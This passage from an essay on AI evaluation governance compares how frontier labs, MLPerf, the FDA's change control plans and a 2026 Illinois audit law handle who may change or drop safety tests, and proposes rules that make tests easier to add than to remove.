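There is a good reason not to name specific tests in a policy. A policy that named a particular biology test in 2024 might have committed the company to a saturated test by 2026. But without named tests, outsiders can't tell whether a model stayed below a threshold because it lacked the ability or because the company chose easy tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 drew much the same complaint.

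The policies also cover who approves policy changes in more detail than who approves test changes. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind's framework provides for regular reviews.

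A team that replaces one biology test with another doesn't change the wording of any threshold, so it may not need the board's approval. But a harder test could have the same effect as a higher threshold. If a model scores 60% on the old test and 45% on the new one, keeping the warning level at 50% removes the warning. Companies could prevent this by requiring the people who approve new thresholds to also approve any change of test that moves a model across an existing threshold.

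### OpenAI's new framework the day before o3

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, one day before it released the models o3 and o4-mini. The new version dropped persuasion from the dangers it covers. OpenAI said it would handle that risk in other ways, such as investigating misuse and restricting the use of its products for political campaigning.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed another change. The original framework of December 2023 said OpenAI would test versions of its models fine-tuned (given extra training) for a particular kind of misuse. The new framework kept this commitment only for models whose weights OpenAI planned to release. Adler complained that OpenAI had left this change out of its list of changes.

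He accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were necessary, but thought it better to withdraw a promise openly than to keep it on paper and ignore it. This is the right standard for judging the change, because readers had to know the requirement was gone before they could weigh the arguments for and against dropping it. Fine-tuning a model for every danger takes time, and outsiders can't easily fine-tune a model whose weights are private. But the tests could have revealed abilities that ordinary prompts don't, and somebody could steal the weights.

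A company that releases models every few months will often revise a policy shortly before one comes out, so the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI changed the framework to get o3 released. OpenAI could avoid the suspicion by assessing its next model under both versions and publishing both conclusions, because the timing would hardly matter if they agreed.

### MLPerf's submission rounds

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software, has stricter rules for changing tests. The industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf, and companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google use the results to promote their products. One long-running test measured how quickly a system could train an image classifier to 75.9% accuracy. The fixed accuracy target stopped companies from claiming a faster time by training a worse model.

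MLPerf works in rounds:

1. Working groups of members agree on the tests and rules for the round.
2. Companies submit their results and supporting code by a common deadline.
3. Entrants inspect each other's submissions and raise objections before publication.
4. MLCommons publishes the results under the round's version number.

MLPerf normally waits for a new round to change its tests. In 2025, for example, it replaced a training test based on GPT-3 with one based on Meta's larger and more recent Llama 3.1 405B for all entrants.

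Companies that want to experiment without waiting for the rules to change can enter the "open" division, which lets them change the model or method. In the "closed" division, entrants must use an equivalent model and follow detailed rules, so that readers can compare their systems directly. A benchmark for language models could similarly have one division with a common harness and another in which each developer uses its own, much as ARC Prize now does with its two harnesses.

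MLPerf lets competitors help write its rules. Their opposing interests help limit conflicts of interest, because a rule that unfairly helps Nvidia hurts AMD, which has the motive and expertise to object. Companies outside the group are less protected because they have no vote, and large members can spend more time on committees than small ones.

It would also work badly for safety tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for first place in a ranking, so each has a reason to oppose a test that favours another. But if all three want to release powerful models, they may all prefer a lenient test for biological dangers, so they can't be relied on to check each other.

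### Plans for changing medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer keep changing an AI medical device as long as each change passes tests agreed beforehand. The manufacturer sets out the tests in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. Congress expressly authorised such plans in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on using them for AI software two years later.

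Under the guidance, a plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer specifies the changes it expects to make.
- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test each new version and release it, and what results count as a pass.
- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks.

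Suppose a company makes software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan lets it retrain the model on images from new scanners and release the new version if it passes a test on scans kept out of the training data. To pass, the new version must detect at least 92% of strokes and correctly clear at least 88% of healthy patients. A version that detects 95% of strokes but clears only 86% of healthy patients fails. The company can't release it under the plan, and changing the pass mark would generally require another FDA review.

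The guidance isn't binding, and no manufacturer has to have a plan. But once the FDA has authorised a device with one, the manufacturer can skip a new application only for changes that follow the plan, which gives it a strong reason to stick to the tests. The plan also fixes the tests in advance, although it constrains later versions of the device more than the original, because the company may already know the original's results when it writes the plan.

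A good plan limits the number of test attempts, because each one gives an inadequate version another chance to pass by luck.

A similar plan could work for routine updates to a language model, such as a faster version that is supposed to have the same abilities. The developer and an outside evaluator could agree on the tests when the original model comes out, and any update that failed them would need a full evaluation. The plan would work less well for a new flagship model. A stroke detector has one intended use, so its manufacturer can describe the likely changes and test for the likely errors, but a new general-purpose model may have abilities that nobody expected when writing the plan.

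### What an auditor in Illinois can check

In 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the largest frontier AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), an independent auditor must check every year whether the developer has complied with the law, and must assess its internal controls. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the California and New York laws don't require independent audits.

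The Illinois law, SB 315, is binding, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But as the law firms describe it, the developer chooses the tests, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework. The auditor can report a developer for dropping a biology test that its framework specifically names, but a developer whose framework requires only "appropriate evaluations" could change tests halfway through and still comply.

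The audit would therefore be more useful if developers wrote specific tests and amendment rules into their frameworks. But the law may encourage developers to keep them vague, because a vague promise is harder to break. Regulators or customers would have to ask for the details.

The auditor will see more than the public does. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor could then compare the tests the developer planned with those it reported. The public will get only a "high-level summary", which the developer must publish within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

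Developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, along with the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or their compliance with their frameworks. A developer that secretly dropped a promised test and still claimed to have followed its framework could therefore break the law before the first audit.

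### Dividing the decision

These systems give the final decision to different people, and each arrangement has its own weakness.

| Who controls the tests | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Most company safety tests | It knows the model best and can act quickly | It may gain from an easier test |
| Competing companies together | MLPerf | Each can object to changes that favour a rival | They may all prefer a lenient safety test |
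| An outside evaluator | The AI Security Institute's own tests | It can use tests the developer hasn't seen | It may need the developer's permission to test the model |
| A regulator | FDA change control plans | It can refuse a change | It needs legal powers, time and expertise |

Auditors don't belong in the table because an auditor who also chose the tests would later be checking their own work and would no longer be independent. It makes more sense for auditors to check whether the people who chose the tests followed the rules.

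The developer should be able to propose changes, because its engineers will often be the first to find a broken question. But an outside evaluator should decide whether to accept a correction, preferably without knowing how it would affect the developer's score. The evaluator also needs some supervision, because it may want to keep a benchmark it has spent years building or add a test that brings it publicity.

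Financial interests could bias any of these people. Illinois lets a developer pay its auditor, but according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the payment can't depend on the result, and neither party may have any other financial interest in the other. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor who wants the same contract next year still has a reason to be lenient. The EU Code is stricter about outside evaluators and excludes anyone who depends financially on the developer. A small firm that earned most of its income from one developer might be excluded even if its fee were fixed.

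Benchmark owners usually face no such rules. For example, when Artificial Analysis denied that its investors had influenced its index, readers had to judge for themselves. At a minimum, anyone who votes on an amendment should declare any payments from developers, any shares in them and any part in building the proposed test. People with a direct interest could still give evidence but shouldn't vote.

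Governments also need limits on changing the tests. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, evaluate their models before release. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) argues that Congress should define which models and risks these reviews cover and set deadlines for them. Without these limits, officials could keep adding tests to delay a company they disliked, or drop one to help a company they favoured.

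A deadline can also prevent evaluators from adding useful tests. IBM's chief executive has called for reviews that take "a few days or a few weeks". The EU Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but an evaluator who discovers a new danger on the nineteenth day will need more time. The rules should allow an extension for a documented new danger, and someone other than the evaluator should decide whether the evidence is strong enough.

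For dangerous abilities, the rules could make tests easier to add than to remove. The developer and an outside evaluator could each add a test alone, but removing one would require the outside evaluator's agreement. If the developer thought an added test was faulty, it could appeal to an independent panel. During the appeal, the test would stay in the battery, and the log would show the developer's objection beside the result.
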